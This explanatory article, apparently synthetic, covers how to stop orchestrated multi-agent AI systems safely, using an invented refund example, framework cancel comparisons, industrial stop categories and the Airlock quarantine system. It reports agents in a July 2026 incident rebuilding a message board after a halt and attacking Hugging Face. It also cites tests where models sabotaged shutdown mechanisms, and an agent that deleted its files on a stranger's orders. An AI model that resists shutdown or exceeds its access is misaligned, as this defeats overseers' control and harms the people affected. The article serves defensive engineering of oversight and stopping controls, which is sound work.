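# Stopping an orchestrated multi-agent AI system safely

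## What has to stop when a multi-agent system is stopped

In an orchestrated multi-agent system, one AI agent divides a job into parts and hands them to other agents, which work on them at the same time. People use such systems for research, programming and other work that splits easily. Stopping one is harder than stopping an ordinary program because the agents are in the middle of different tasks, and some of their work has already had effects outside the system, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) recounts that halting the experiments did not end the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

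### The parts of the system

A language model produces only text, so paying a bill or deleting a file requires another program, called the harness, to read the text and act on it. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs the actions specified in it, and sends back the results, repeating until the job is done. The harness also stores the transcript of the conversation and applies the permissions that determine what the model may do without asking a person.

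A tool call is the part of the model's reply that requests an action. It names a tool (say, "issue a refund"), fills in the details and carries an identifier so that the harness can match each result to its call when several run at once. Joshi treats the model's reply as a request rather than a decision. This matters for stopping because, whatever the reply contains, nothing outside the model changes until the harness runs the call.

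An agent consists of a model and a harness. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop normally ends by itself. In the agent-building framework described in *Orchestral AI* (2026), it ends when the model replies without calling a tool or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. A person can end it sooner only if someone has built a way to interrupt it.

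An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job and assigns the parts to other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that carries out a part assigned by an orchestrator or another sub-agent. The orchestrator can start a sub-agent with an ordinary tool call, but the sub-agent then runs its own loop, with its own model requests and tool calls. Anthropic's lead agent started three to five sub-agents at a time, and each used three or more tools in parallel, so even at the low end nine tool calls could be running at once.

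In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes a programming session in which his orchestrator launched four sub-agents at once to rework part of a code base. Three took five and a half, seven and about twelve minutes, and the fourth was still running when he described the session. Had he pressed Stop after eight minutes, two sub-agents would have finished and two would have been partway through their work.

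### One action from decision to confirmation

What a stop can do about an unfinished action, such as a sub-agent's refund to a customer, depends on how far the action has progressed.

The refund begins as a tool call in the model's reply that specifies the customer and the amount. At this stage the refund is only text, and the harness can discard it without consequence.

Next the harness sends the call to the payment service. Joshi's rule is that the harness should log the call before running it, so that a crash moments later still leaves evidence that a payment may be under way.

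Then the service accepts the job. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, has a *Tasks* extension for jobs too slow to answer at once. A server that accepts such a job replies with a task identifier instead of a result, and it must not send the identifier until it has stored the task durably. From then on, the job can outlive the program that asked for it. The sender can still ask for cancellation, but the server need only acknowledge the request, and the task may finish anyway. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, notes that in the November 2025 version a cancellation returned the state of the task instead. An acknowledged cancellation therefore doesn't show whether the refund went through.

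After acceptance, the service carries out the refund and the money moves. This is the effect, a change outside the agents. A later stop cannot prevent it.

The last step is confirmation, when the service's reply reaches the harness, which records the outcome and passes it to the model. Someone still has to read the reply carefully, because under the Tasks extension a task counts as "completed" even when the tool returned an error. A refund task marked "completed" may therefore not have issued the refund.

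An action is in flight from its dispatch until its confirmation, and during that time the sender cannot see which stage it has reached. If no reply comes, the request may have failed on its way out, leaving the customer unpaid, or the reply may have failed on its way back, after the customer was paid. The sub-agent cannot tell these cases apart. Joshi's remedy after a crash is to put a stand-in result in the transcript, "outcome unknown, check before repeating", so that the model does not mistake a missing reply for a failure and pay twice. The label is cautious, since his own harness also applies it to calls that never started.

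### Ten sub-agents paying refunds

The example used from here on is invented, including its numbers. An orchestrator at a shop runs ten sub-agents that issue customer refunds. The sub-agents share a queue of sixty tasks, each for one refund. A sub-agent takes a task, spends three seconds deciding how much to refund and two seconds on a request to a payment service, then takes the next task, so each cycle lasts five seconds. The rule the sub-agents use to calculate refunds is wrong, so one refund in four overpays the customer by $80.

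Three rates follow:

- Ten sub-agents with one refund each per five seconds make 10 ÷ 5 = 2 refunds a second.
- Each refund is in flight for the two seconds of its request, so the average number in flight is the rate times the duration, 2 × 2 = 4.
- A quarter of the refunds lose $80 each, so the expected loss is 2 × ¼ × $80 = $40 a second.

The middle figure follows from Little's law, a basic result in the study of queues. Each sub-agent spends two fifths of its cycle waiting for the payment service, so on average four of the ten are waiting and the other six are still deciding.

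These figures are averages, and the number of refunds in flight when someone stops the system may be different. If all ten sub-agents had started together and kept in step, ten refunds would be in flight for two seconds and none for the next three. The average would still be four, but a person stopping the system would find either ten or none. The loss of $40 a second is also an average. Over ten seconds the system pays twenty refunds, and the $400 it loses comes from the five or so that are wrong.

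Most of the risk is in the queue. At two refunds a second, the sub-agents will take the last of the sixty waiting tasks after thirty seconds, and if nobody intervenes, about fifteen of those refunds will overpay, by $1,200 in total. The four refunds in flight carry an expected overpayment of $80. A stop can prevent the entire $1,200 loss because the queued refunds have not been decided yet, but it may be too late to prevent the $80 loss.

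### What a safe stop is for

The person who stops this system wants it to have no further effects, so no more money should move after the stop. This covers the queue, refunds that the sub-agents have decided on but not sent, and refunds that the payment service has accepted but can still drop. It does not cover refunds that have already gone through. Writing about stopping AI systems under test in *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) points out that shutdown reaches only activity still under the operator's control and cannot necessarily undo outside effects that have already happened.

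The same person wants a known state, in which somebody can say whether each refund went through. The system's own report is not enough for this. Joshi interrupted his harness four seconds into a thirty-second command. In all three runs, the result immediately read "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. He is one author testing his own harness in one mode, so we can't tell from this how common the fault is, but it does show that a system can report a stop while the process is still running. Lu proposes an independent verifier, which the agents cannot alter, to check for running processes, pending tasks and permissions that still work.

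The shop will want to resume, because it still owes money to the customers in the queue and three in four refunds were correct. Anthropic's engineers found that restarting agents from the beginning after an error was expensive and frustrated users, so they built their system to resume from where an agent had stopped. But if the ten sub-agents resume with the old rule, the shop will lose $40 a second again. Lu asks for a checked configuration before any restart, and for a review of any saved state the system will reuse.

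These aims conflict. Killing all ten sub-agents at once is the quickest way to prevent further effects, but it also removes the programs that were waiting for the four replies, so money may move without anything in the system recording it. Waiting two seconds for the replies settles what happened to those four refunds but lets them go through, and on average one of the four is an overpayment. Saving enough to resume also takes time, and if the sub-agents keep working while somebody copies their state, they keep losing money and the copy is out of date before it is finished. Cancelling each request can also leave the outcome of a refund unknown. Under the Model Context Protocol's cancellation rules for ordinary requests, a client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled, so it may discard the only message that would have shown whether the customer got the money.

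Operators can stop a system in several ways, each of which favours some of these aims over others. In a graceful halt, nothing new starts, and running actions may continue to a safe point before a deadline. A safe point is a moment when an agent can stop without leaving an action half done. For a refund sub-agent, that means any time before it sends the request, or just after the reply arrives. The framework in *Orchestral AI* has a simple mechanism of this kind. The program checks a flag as it works through its tool calls, so a person can halt a long computation without corrupting the conversation.

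A hard stop ends the processes at once, whatever they are doing. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes an orchestrator that can kill a subtask's process when the subtask keeps looping on the same error or has gone to the wrong website. The orchestrator marks the subtask as cancelled and keeps its entry for audit. In Garg's session, one sub-agent ran a command that set aside uncommitted changes across the whole code base, then a second command to restore them, while other sub-agents were writing files there. Nothing broke, but a hard stop between the two commands could have left the other sub-agents' work set aside, with no agent running to restore it.

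Isolation means cutting an agent's network connections, its credentials or its link to the model. The agent's process may keep running, but it can no longer reach anything that depends on the access it lost. Zhan and colleagues tried a narrow form of this on a smart-home assistant that had read a corrupted schedule. Their controller withdrew only the assistant's permission to send device commands. No further faulty command reached the lamp, but the fault stayed in the assistant's memory. The assistant kept answering its users, and in the runs where the alert came late, none of its answers was correct.

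State capture means saving what somebody will need to resume or investigate the work, and it doesn't stop anything by itself. Anthropic's lead agent, for instance, saves its plan to a separate memory at the start, because the system cuts off the model's working context once it grows past 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words a model reads), and the plan could be lost. In the refund system, the state to capture includes the queue, the ten transcripts, the rule in force, and a list of the payment requests that have had no reply. Without that list, whoever restarts the sub-agents has to choose between paying some customers twice and leaving others unpaid.

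## Why actions continue after the orchestrator stops

Suppose someone at the shop notices the overpayments and stops only the orchestrator. By then the tasks are in the queue and the ten sub-agents are running. The sub-agents don't need the orchestrator to take the next task, decide on an amount or send a request to the payment service, so they carry on.

At two refunds a second, the 60 queued refunds and the four in flight take about 32 seconds to complete. One in four overpays by $80, so the expected overpayment is 64 × ¼ × $80 = $1,280. The other six sub-agents were each deciding on a refund when the orchestrator stopped, and those six refunds add three seconds and another $120. The shop loses as much as if nobody had intervened, although the screen correctly shows that the orchestrator has stopped.

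Some work continues after a stop because it doesn't depend on the orchestrator. Other work starts because the stop triggers mechanisms meant to keep a system running when part of it fails.

### Work that does not depend on the orchestrator

Whether a sub-agent survives depends first on where it runs. If it runs inside the orchestrator's process, it ends when that process ends. If it has its own process, perhaps on another machine, losing the orchestrator affects it only when it has a result to return. The refund sub-agents can work through the whole queue without returning anything. Similarly, in Lu's example, an agent starts a program to carry out a test task, and stopping the agent may leave the program running, as happened with Joshi's thirty-second command.

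When a caller cancels a request that a remote service has already accepted, whether the work stops depends largely on whether the service's own code checks for cancellation as it runs. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents' jobs across cloud servers and local devices, reports a test using a twelve-stage job in which each stage waited 200 milliseconds and then wrote a record. The experimenters requested cancellation once three records had appeared. One version of the job checked for cancellation before each write and stopped after the third stage in every run. The other version didn't check and completed all twelve stages, writing eight or nine of its records after the system had responded to the cancellation request.

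If each stage had been a refund in a batch of twelve, the shop would have received its answer and then refunded eight or nine more customers over nearly two seconds. The test covered 24 runs of an artificial job, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how many real services lack the check. Even the version with the check could stop only between stages. It could not interrupt arbitrary code or a request that a model was already answering.

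An agent may also have arranged work for later. If the orchestrator has told a scheduler to retry all failed refunds at midnight, the scheduler stores the job and the time, and will start the job even if the orchestrator no longer exists. Work can also be triggered by an event through a webhook, an address that a service calls when that event happens. Suppose the shop's payment service calls a webhook each time a bank rejects a refund, and the webhook starts a new agent to deal with the rejection. A refund issued this afternoon can then start an agent tomorrow if the bank rejects it that day. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares stopping an agent system with shutting down a chemical plant, where operators have to follow a set order. A halted agent system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them.

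Access can also remain after an agent stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists delegated credentials among the things a single task can create, along with remote subtasks, reservations and operations at outside providers. If the orchestrator has given each sub-agent a key to the payment service, ending the orchestrator's process does not revoke those keys. Revoking the orchestrator's own key may not be enough either, because a sub-agent may hold a key derived from it before the revocation, or another provider may already have accepted a message sent with it.

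Revoking an agent's access is easier than retracting information it has already read. All ten sub-agents have the wrong refund rule in their transcripts, and stopping the agent that wrote the rule, or correcting the rule at its source, leaves ten copies in use. The error can also spread beyond the sub-agents. An accounting agent that has read the day's refund total may be about to transfer money to cover it, and stopping all ten sub-agents won't stop the transfer. Cancelling pending calls doesn't solve this, because agents may not have issued most of the harmful calls yet. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 faulty effects that were still preventable when the alert came.

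### Work that the stop sets off

Many task queues keep a task after handing it to a worker and delete it only when the worker confirms that it has finished. If no confirmation arrives within a time limit, the queue gives the task to another worker, so that it isn't lost if the first worker crashes.

Suppose the operator kills all ten sub-agents at once. This leaves ten unconfirmed tasks in the queue, and on average the payment service has already received the requests for four of them. If another worker is still connected, or someone starts one later, the queue will hand out all ten tasks again. Those customers may then be refunded twice, unless the payment service recognises the repeated requests. This can cost more than the original fault, because a wrong refund loses $80 while a duplicate loses the whole amount.

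Another worker may well replace one that is killed, because production systems often run under a supervisor, a program that starts other programs and replaces any that die. If the shop has set its supervisor to keep ten sub-agents running, killing all ten produces ten new ones with the same rule and the same queue, because the supervisor treats a deliberate kill the same as a crash. Unless the operator changes the supervisor's settings first, the hard stop delays the losses by only a few seconds.

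Even without an automatic restart, actions can resume if new agents are started with the old access. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents had used legitimately held credentials for a shared software repository to turn it into a message board. According to Zhan and colleagues, halting the experiments and wiping the repository interrupted this for less than two days. Newly started agents built a second board, on which about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

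Cancelling one part of a job can also release the parts that were waiting for it. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, a subtask starts when the subtasks it depends on are complete, and a cancelled subtask counts as complete. This is sensible when the aim is to finish the job without one unhelpful branch, but hazardous when the aim is to stop. Suppose the shop had one subtask checking a batch of refunds and another paying it. Cancelling the check would allow the payment to start, so the orchestrator has to remove or change the later subtasks too.

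In the most awkward case, which Lu describes, a program monitors a regular signal from an agent and starts a task if the signal stops. Engineers build such programs for good reasons, such as bringing in a standby when the main system fails. At the shop, a standby orchestrator might check for a message from the main one every ten seconds. Ten seconds after the operator stops the main orchestrator, the standby starts ten sub-agents of its own. If the first ten are still working, there are now twenty, and the system loses $80 a second instead of $40 until the queue is empty.

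When a waiting task is triggered by the loss of an agent's signal, the usual step of stopping the agent first causes the harm. Lu therefore has the operator disable the waiting task before touching the agent. If the service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops. Somebody must also know that the trigger exists. They can learn this only from records kept while the agents were running, because a waiting trigger may show no activity until the signal disappears.

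Losing contact can also make a system safe. Perez notes that in a common design for process plants, losing power or a control signal moves the plant towards a safe state. Leases apply that idea to agents, whose permission to act expires unless it is renewed.

### What a cancel reaches in current frameworks

Developers mostly build agents on existing frameworks. Nearly all of these have a function called "cancel" or "stop", but what it does varies a good deal. Zhan and colleagues compared seven frameworks and protocols, using official documentation and released code. The seven include A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol through which agents on different servers give each other tasks; LangGraph, which arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps; and two Microsoft frameworks, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. The table below gives their findings and the versions they examined. Its last row, on the Eino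 framework, comes from CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*.

| Framework and version | What a cancel reaches | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 (SDK 1.2.3) | One task | All other tasks, and possibly the cancelled one |
| LangGraph 1.2.16 | One run, or several in bulk | A tool call that has already started |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | One run, with its asynchronous tools and code-running processes | Synchronous tools, and the message now in progress |
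| Semantic Kernel 1.45.0 | One orchestration (an experimental feature), or the whole runtime | Agents that have already received a message |
| CrewAI 1.15.28 | Nothing: it has limits on time and iterations but no cancel | Everything, until a limit applies |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 | One streamed run, at once or after the current turn | Synchronous tools |
| Model Context Protocol, revision of 28 July 2026 (SDK 2.3.0) | One request or one task | The work itself, if the receiver ignores the cancel |
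| Eino, from v0.9.0-alpha.9 | The root agent | Sub-agents nested in its tools, unless the caller asks for recursion |

A2A has no command that cancels everything. The operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one at a time. Suppose the ten refund sub-agents are on ten servers and each cancellation takes three seconds by hand. The first sub-agent stops after three seconds and the tenth after thirty. Before they have all stopped, they complete about 33 refunds, with an expected overpayment of $660. A script would be much faster, but someone has to write it beforehand and know all ten addresses. A cancellation can also fail, because A2A guarantees only that it will be attempted.

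In AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK, it matters whether the programmer wrote a tool to be asynchronous or synchronous. An asynchronous tool gives control back to the program whenever it has to wait, for instance for a reply from a payment service, and the framework can cancel it at that point. A synchronous tool keeps control until it returns. Two refund tools that look identical to the model may therefore respond differently to the same Stop button. Cancelling the asynchronous tool only stops the framework from waiting for the reply, and the payment service still has the request.

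By default, a cancel in Eino stops only the orchestrator, or root agent. The programmer must add the WithRecursive option to pass the cancel on to sub-agents that the root agent runs as tools. CloudWeGo advises, "When in doubt, don't add it." That may suit a chat service in which a user has changed their mind, but it's poor advice for a system that moves money.

How far a stop reaches also varies between functions within Eino. Its loop for long-running agents has its own stop function, which lets the current turn finish when called without options. The function's immediate and graceful versions both pass the stop on to nested agents. An urgent message can interrupt the current turn, but the interruption reaches nested agents only if the programmer has also set a timeout. Testing one of these functions therefore doesn't show how the others behave. The feature first appeared in an alpha release,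 so the defaults may change.

The Model Context Protocol can't realistically guarantee that a cancellation will stop the work, because the receiver may be another company's server running an operation it can't interrupt.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that, across the frameworks they compared, stopping work already under way is mostly cooperative. The only forced stops they found were those that kill a process. They also found no control that traces which agents have read a bad output. Much of their comparison rests on documentation, and they were arguing for their own system, which does trace this. But Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, measured the behavior of stop controls in several agent frameworks and reached a similar conclusion about cancellation, finding that cancellations and timeouts could leave work running. Khan also found that while one branch of a job was paused for a person's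 approval, a parallel branch could still act.

Khan calls the gap latent rather than prevalent because a pause can leak only if a parallel call exists, and on realistic tasks current models mostly make their consequential calls one after another. This is somewhat reassuring for a single agent, but much less so for an orchestrated system. Each refund sub-agent makes one payment at a time, but with ten of them running, an average of four payments are in flight.

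### Where an agent system can be halted

The frameworks' controls all act on the agent's program, but somebody could also intervene elsewhere. Perez, a legal scholar, identifies six places to intervene, and records who usually controls each one and what a halt there does not stop.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
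| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | A program that may retry, switch tools or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The possibility of starting the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program, with tool calls already issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already in use, since export controls cover only their acquisition |
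| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere, and possibly corrupted logs |

For the refund system, the first three sites are the practical ones. If the model provider stops the model's output, the six sub-agents that are still deciding can't finish, and the sixty tasks stay in the queue. If the shop cuts the connection to the payment service, no new refund can go out that way, but the sub-agents keep taking tasks and failing at the last step. They may empty the queue without paying anyone, or try another route, such as store credit, if they have a tool for it. If the shop shuts down the server, the sub-agents end, and the tasks stay in the queue until someone restarts the program. None of these halts recalls the four requests that the payment service already has.

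Halting the system at any of the six sites does not undo effects that have already happened. Perez calls this the "blind spot" of stopping. He includes even changed records in a database the deployer owns among these effects.

Control is also divided. The shop controls its own connections and program, but it has to ask the model provider to stop the model for everyone, which it would not normally want. A cloud operator could shut down the server but could not tell a correct refund from a wrong one. The law does little to coordinate these powers. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found seven with a binding requirement about stopping and none that provides for a halt at several sites at once.

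He presents the map as schematic, and the sites are not numbered in the order they should be shut down. The map also omits a site that the July incident exposed, the channel through which the agents communicated. Closing the shared repository would have stopped the agents from communicating through it, but each would have kept running with whatever it had already read.

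## Choosing what to stop and how abruptly

An operator who can halt the system at one of these sites still has to choose how abruptly to stop it and how much of it to stop. An abrupt stop kills the refund sub-agents' processes immediately, while a gentler one lets them finish their current requests. The stop could cover one sub-agent, all ten, or every agent that has read the wrong refund rule. Machine safety has standards for both choices, but they are more useful for deciding how abruptly to stop agents than for deciding which agents to stop.

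### Three ways to stop a machine

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls robots and other machines, describes the three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The categories differ in when, or whether, power is removed. Category 0 removes power at once, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled. Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to rest, then removes the power. Category 2 brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on. A robot in a category 2 stop could still move, so its safety controller monitors whether it stays where it stopped, as *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains.

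Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, but *Physical AI* notes an exception for machines that would become more dangerous without power. Cutting the power can release a load or make a robot fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a work cell that therefore keeps its walking robot powered, so that it can stop upright and balance. The paper likens this to category 1, but only tentatively, because the final classification depends on whether and when the robot's own controls remove the power.

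For agents, a hard stop corresponds to category 0. A graceful halt that ends the processes once their requests have finished corresponds to category 1. A halt that leaves the processes loaded and idle resembles category 2 and needs the same monitoring. Something outside the sub-agents has to check that no refund request goes out during the pause.

Killing a sub-agent doesn't stop the payment service, which can still complete any refund it has accepted. This differs from cutting power to a robot arm, which removes the energy behind the arm's movement.

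A halted system may also need some part to keep running so that it stays halted. Perez recounts how, in July 2013, a train carrying crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. Firefighters dealing with a fire in the lead locomotive shut it down, as railway instructions directed, which left no engine supplying the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Similarly, if one program in an agent system is blocking payment requests from paused sub-agents, an operator who shuts that program down along with everything else may let the requests through.

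*ARC-2* (2026), a proposed compliance framework whose examples include care robots, separates withdrawing a system's authority from physically stopping it. A robot lifting a patient may lose permission to continue its task but still need power to put the patient down. The framework's proposed responses include a reduced mode of operation, a category 1 or 2 stop if handing over control would take too long, and a category 0 stop for breaches of hard safety limits. For the shop, withdrawing authority would mean the sub-agents can't send new refund requests but can still receive replies to old ones.

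The framework also treats stopping as a risk decision, subject to the same principles as continuing. Lawmakers have seldom done so. Perez found only two proposals that weigh the harm a shutdown could cause, one of them a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

### Escalators, process plants and railways

Perez compares agent systems with three older technologies that people have had to learn to stop. On an escalator, the danger is visible, anyone may press the stop button, and stopping usually makes the riders safer. People may still fail to press it. At Davis station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

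The comparison supports letting any employee who sees the overpayments close the refund queue without waiting for a manager. It does not extend to everyone who can send the agents a message, so a stop command needs a check on who is giving it. Perez cites an agent that shut down, erased its files and handed over its administrative rights on the orders of a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

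Trained operators shut a process plant down in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, such as a runaway reaction. California's refinery rules let any employee recommend a shutdown, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Plant shutdown is a good model for stopping agents with half-finished work, such as Garg's sub-agent that had set aside the other sub-agents' uncommitted changes. But a plant's engineers know its equipment and can write the sequence in advance. An orchestrator decides during the job how many sub-agents to start and what each will do, so a written procedure can't list every process that will have to be stopped.

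On a railway, stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. A passenger alarm on a modern train therefore applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations the train keeps moving while the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out. Continuing to the platform is close to a graceful halt, with the platform as the safe point.

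An operator who presses Stop and sees sub-agents still working may conclude that the stop has failed and kill everything. Passengers in a smoke-filled carriage at Holland Park station in London reacted similarly in 2013. They pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The operator's screen should show that the halt has begun and how many requests remain.

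Unlike these technologies, an agent might work against its own stop. Perez cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehavior measured. Perez treats these experiments as showing what is possible rather than what is common, because the dilemmas were stylized and the models often suspected a test. Even so, a graceful halt shouldn't depend on asking the model to finish up. The harness can refuse new tool calls regardless of the model's reply.

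### What each stop costs the shop

Suppose the shop discovers the faulty rule while sixty refunds are waiting and four are in progress. It could let the sub-agents finish the queue, halt them gracefully, or kill them immediately.

Finishing the queue would lose the $1,280 calculated earlier, not counting the six refunds that sub-agents are still deciding on. In a graceful halt, the harness discards those six decisions and nothing more leaves the queue. The four requests already in flight finish, with an expected loss of $80.

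A hard stop also ends the connections to the payment service. Suppose the service has already accepted two of the four requests and drops the others. The expected overpayment falls to 2 × ¼ × $80 = $40. But the shop no longer knows which refunds went through, and if each check takes $30 of staff time, checking all four costs $120.

| Stop | Refunds that still go through | Expected overpayment | Cost of checking | Total |
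|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the queue | 64 | $1,280 | $0 | $1,280 |
| Graceful halt | 4 | $80 | $0 | $80 |
| Hard stop | 2 | $40 | $120 | $160 |

The hard stop prevents more overpayments but costs twice as much as the graceful halt. It would be cheaper if each wrong refund overpaid by more than $240. For an overpayment of L dollars per wrong refund, the graceful halt costs 4 × ¼ × L = L, and the hard stop costs 2 × ¼ × L + 120 = L/2 + 120. The two are equal at L = $240.

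The number of refunds in flight doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies every term. In general, a hard stop is cheaper than letting actions finish when

share of actions it prevents × share that are faulty × loss per faulty action > cost of settling one unknown outcome.

For the shop, the left side is ½ × ¼ × $80 = $10, against $30 on the right. The answer depends on facts the operator may not know during an emergency. If every refund were wrong, the threshold would fall from $240 to $60, and killing the sub-agents would be the better choice. If the payment service had already accepted nine requests in ten, the threshold would rise to $1,200, because the kill would stop only one request in ten. If good records let the shop check an outcome for $5, the threshold would be $40, and killing the sub-agents would again be the better choice.

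The rule leaves out some of the harm a hard stop can do, which belongs on the right-hand side. A hard stop can damage half-finished work, and if the queue gives killed sub-agents' tasks to new ones, customers may be refunded twice. The rule also assumes that an action does a fixed amount of harm. If a sub-agent is copying customer records to an outside server, each extra second exposes more of them, and the operator has to compare the harm the copying would do in the remaining time with the harm of interrupting it.

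A deadline limits the risk of waiting. The shop's requests normally take two seconds, so it might allow five and then kill any requests still running. If one request hangs, the shop has one unknown outcome to check, for $30, instead of four.

Hesitating can cost more than choosing the wrong stop. The graceful halt and the hard stop differ in cost by $80, which the running system loses in two seconds. The operator should close the queue immediately, since both stops require that, and the shop should decide beforehand how to handle requests in flight.

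The operator can also treat the sub-agents differently. If one of the four requests is for $5,000 and the others are for small amounts, it may make sense to kill the sub-agent handling the $5,000 request and let the other three finish.

### How much of the system to stop

ISO's (2015) standard on emergency stops uses "span of control" to mean the predetermined section of machinery that a stop button covers. An engineer can mark out that section on a production line because the machines stay where they are. In an agent system, the part that needs to stop depends on which agents have read the faulty output, which can change from one second to the next. A stop that is too narrow leaves some agents acting on that output, while one that is too wide interrupts work that was never at risk.

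*Airlock*, the system that Zhan and colleagues built, works out the boundary when an alert arrives, using a record of which agent read what. A program on each host machine handles every message between agents, every read of shared data and every registered outside action, and logs them in order. Agents have to go through this program because they don't hold the credentials for devices. A central controller combines the logs into a graph, with arrows from each output to the work that used it. Arrows also join successive turns of a conversation, because later turns may draw on earlier ones. If an agent doesn't declare which of its inputs it used, the program treats them all as used.

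When an alert identifies a faulty output, the controller traces forward along the arrows. A piece of work counts as tainted if it is the source of the fault or used something that was already tainted at the time. At the shop, a sub-agent that finished before the faulty rule appeared would be clean. The ten sub-agents that read the rule would be tainted, and so would the accounting agent that read their refund total.

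The controller can then respond in two ways. The default is full quarantine, which pauses every tainted agent's work, blocks its outgoing actions and holds its outputs. This is simple, but it also stops the agents' harmless work.

The alternative to full quarantine is a minimum-cost cut. The operator first marks as protected the outside actions, such as payments or device commands, that tainted work must never trigger. The controller draws a second graph of the work still running and the actions it could take next. It then looks for the set of blocks that cuts every path from tainted work to a protected action with the least estimated disruption to healthy work. If the refund sub-agents also answered customers' emails, full quarantine would stop the emails too. A cut could withdraw only their permission to pay, although their emails might still quote the wrong refund rule.

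A block is useful only if it arrives in time, so the controller counts it only when

time now + planning time + time to apply the block < earliest time the action could happen.

By default, Zhan and colleagues allow 50 milliseconds for planning and 400 for applying the block, so they don't count a block as stopping a command due in 300 milliseconds. Finding the least disruptive set of blocks is computationally hard in general. It is much easier when the blocks are nested, as when pausing an agent also blocks all its payments. A standard calculation then found the answer in about 0.03 milliseconds.

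The agents keep working during all this, and a message sent before the alert may reach another agent after it. Airlock therefore blocks first and releases later:

1. The controller applies an initial cut and has the host programs hold new actions from any agent that tainted work could still reach. If time is short, it blocks more widely.
2. Each host confirms the blocks and reports its current position in its log.
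3. The controller reads every log up to the reported position, updates the trace, and checks that no path to a protected action remains.
4. Only then does it recalculate the cheapest cut and release the blocks it no longer needs. If part of a log is missing, it releases nothing.

Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted work can trigger a protected action once the check in step 3 succeeds. The proof doesn't cover actions between the alert and that check, an interval with a median of 0.18 seconds in their main tests. The refund system would lose about $7 in that time if nothing was blocking it.

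### How selective stops performed

One of the two smart-home tests used the assistant mentioned earlier, which controlled a desk lamp and got its faulty schedule from a planning agent. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule, so a well-targeted stop would leave that agent running. The alert came either before the assistant read the schedule or fifteen seconds after it began serving users. The table gives averages over five runs, with the early alert first.

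| Control | Faulty lamp commands | Correct answers | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block the faulty output at its source | 0 / 13 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Cut the source's future links | 17 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the source's whole team | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
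| Airlock: minimum-cost cut | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

With the early alert, blocking the schedule at its source did better than Airlock and preserved all 45 answers. Each version of Airlock blocked the schedule before the assistant read it in only one of five runs. With the late alert, blocking the source did not help, because the assistant already had the schedule in its memory. Stopping the whole team protected the lamp, but only because it shut down the assistant.

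The late result fits the earlier finding by Zhan and colleagues that agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions when the alert fired. Agents that had read the faulty output, or agents downstream of them, had yet to issue the other 75.

The researchers also ran 54 trials of seven-agent workflows, with fixed programs in place of language models. Blocking the source's output prevented all further harm in only 3 trials, cutting its future links in 12, and stopping its whole team in 15. Stopping the team failed in the other 39 because the fault had already spread to agents outside it. Both versions of Airlock succeeded in all 54 trials, as did stopping every task downstream of the source. However, stopping every downstream task preserved a median of only 38% of the healthy work at risk, compared with 83% for full quarantine and 100% for the minimum-cost cut.

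Those medians make the more complicated method look better than it is. In matched runs, the cut preserved an average of 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance. The cut had a clear advantage only when tainted agents kept taking undeclared actions and starting new tasks. In that case, it preserved all of the healthy work, while full quarantine preserved 54%. For a system like the shop's, where the sub-agents follow a bad rule but don't start tasks of their own, quarantine would probably be enough.

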